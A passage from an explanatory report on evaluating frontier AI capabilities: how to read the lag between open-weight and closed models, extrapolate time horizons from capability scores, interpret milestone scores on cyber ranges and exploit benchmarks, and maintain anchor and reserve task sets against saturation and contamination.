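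The lag doesn't measure how fast the best models improve. If both groups improved twice as fast, the lag in months would halve even though the gap in capability stayed the same. The lag can also shorten while the gap widens. The midpoint of AISI's range for the lag fell from 8 months to 5.5 months. At the earlier doubling time of 8 months, an 8-month lag equals one doubling of the time horizon. At the later doubling time of 4.7 months, a 5.5-month lag equals about 1.2 doublings.

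The result also depends on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's V4 Pro model appeared to be about two months behind the leading American models on benchmarks that DeepSeek had selected, but it was about eight months behind on CAISI's broader suite, which covers five fields and includes private tests. CAISI had committed to its suite before seeing the results, which makes its figure more credible. Epoch AI adds that open-weight developers may tune their models to public benchmarks more aggressively, which would make the lag look shorter than it is.

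Even on one range, the lag depends on whether models are compared by average progress or first completion. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average. Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 in February, which suggests a lag of about five months. But Kimi K3 also completed the range once in ten attempts, which no closed model had done before April, so the lag by first completion was about three months.

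### Milestones and extrapolated horizons

The share of milestones reached distinguishes between models that never finish a task, but it can't be compared across different tests. It also gives early and later steps of The Last Ones equal weight, whereas a measure based on human time would give more weight to the later steps because they take longer.

A milestone score can also hide whether a model achieved the most important result. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, more than half of the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. But it didn't run its own code on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20. Milestone scores can reach a ceiling, too. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones.

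Extrapolation keeps the familiar unit of hours. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between the capability scores of some models and the logarithms of their METR time horizons, then checked it on the rest. The scores explained 85% of the variation in log horizons. The relation was:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

Capability here is on the paper's original scale, where GPT-5 scored 2.65, not the later scale, which fixes GPT-5 at 150. An evaluator could use the formula to estimate a horizon for a model too capable for METR's tasks to measure, but small errors in the capability estimate produce large errors in the horizon. An increase of 0.2 in capability, roughly the spread among the paper's ten best models, doubles the horizon. The paper's forecast for October 2028 was a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

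Time horizons longer than the longest task people were timed on do not measure human work, so it is more honest to report hours up to that length and points beyond it. Cost per success can show improvement even after success rates reach 100%, but it also changes whenever a developer changes its prices.

### Maintaining a series of tests

A linked ability scale is probably the best basis for a long-term trend, if the evaluator links each new test to the old one before the old one saturates. In the worked example, model B could be used to link the tests because it failed some old tasks and solved some new ones. Once every current model solves all the old tasks, the evaluator can link the tests only by using older models.

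The evaluator should therefore keep a fixed set of old tasks as anchors. AISI's comparison of open and closed models used 70 of its 96 narrow tasks for this reason. Easy anchors are still worth keeping for weaker models, and Epoch AI likewise includes saturated benchmarks in its general index to extend the series further back. A useful anchor set has tasks of many difficulties. However, *A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, explains that tasks of similar difficulty measure a narrow range precisely, while the same number of tasks spread over a wide range gives noisier results at every level.

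Anchors can become easier, especially those based on real software, because people publish the answers. Suppose new models have an ability of 3 and the anchors have a difficulty of 2, so the models should solve each anchor 73% of the time. If they solve one anchor almost every time and the others at the expected rate, the answer to that one has probably leaked. The evaluator should stop using it as an anchor and refit the scale without it.

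Each new suite also needs results from several generations of models, preferably from different developers. At least three or four of these models should score well away from 0% and 100%. Epoch AI includes a model in its general index only if at least four of its benchmark scores are between 10% and 90%. Developers may withdraw older closed models, so the evaluator should run them on the new tasks while they are still available. Open-weight models are useful permanent references because, as AISI notes, their providers can't change or withdraw them. Irregular could rerun the same reference models on every dated snapshot of FrontierCyber, under the original conditions, to estimate how much the benchmark's difficulty has changed.

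Evaluators should hold some tasks in reserve from the beginning. If they randomly split 100 new tasks into 60 for immediate use and 40 for later, the two groups should be about equally hard. If a later model solves 70% of the used tasks but only 50% of the reserved ones, it may have learned from the used tasks. This 20-point difference is about two standard errors, which is enough to justify an investigation but not to prove contamination.

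Testing a closed model usually means sending the task to the developer's servers, which exposes the task. CAISI runs open-weight models on servers it controls, and an evaluator could do the same to estimate the difficulty of reserve tasks without revealing them. This works only for tasks that open-weight models sometimes solve, so the difficulty of the hardest reserve tasks will remain uncertain until the evaluator tests a stronger model on them.

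Finally, the evaluator should publish the version of the test alongside the model version, date and settings. CAISI reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench on 8 July 2026, while its joint report with AISI, first published on 23 July, gives 24%. The joint report doesn't explain the difference, which is about a third of the 8-point gap it shows between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Refitting a linked scale can also change the scores of old models that nobody has retested. The evaluator should archive every edition of the scale with its data and recalculate the whole trend at each update, because adding a new point to an old edition's line would mix two scales.
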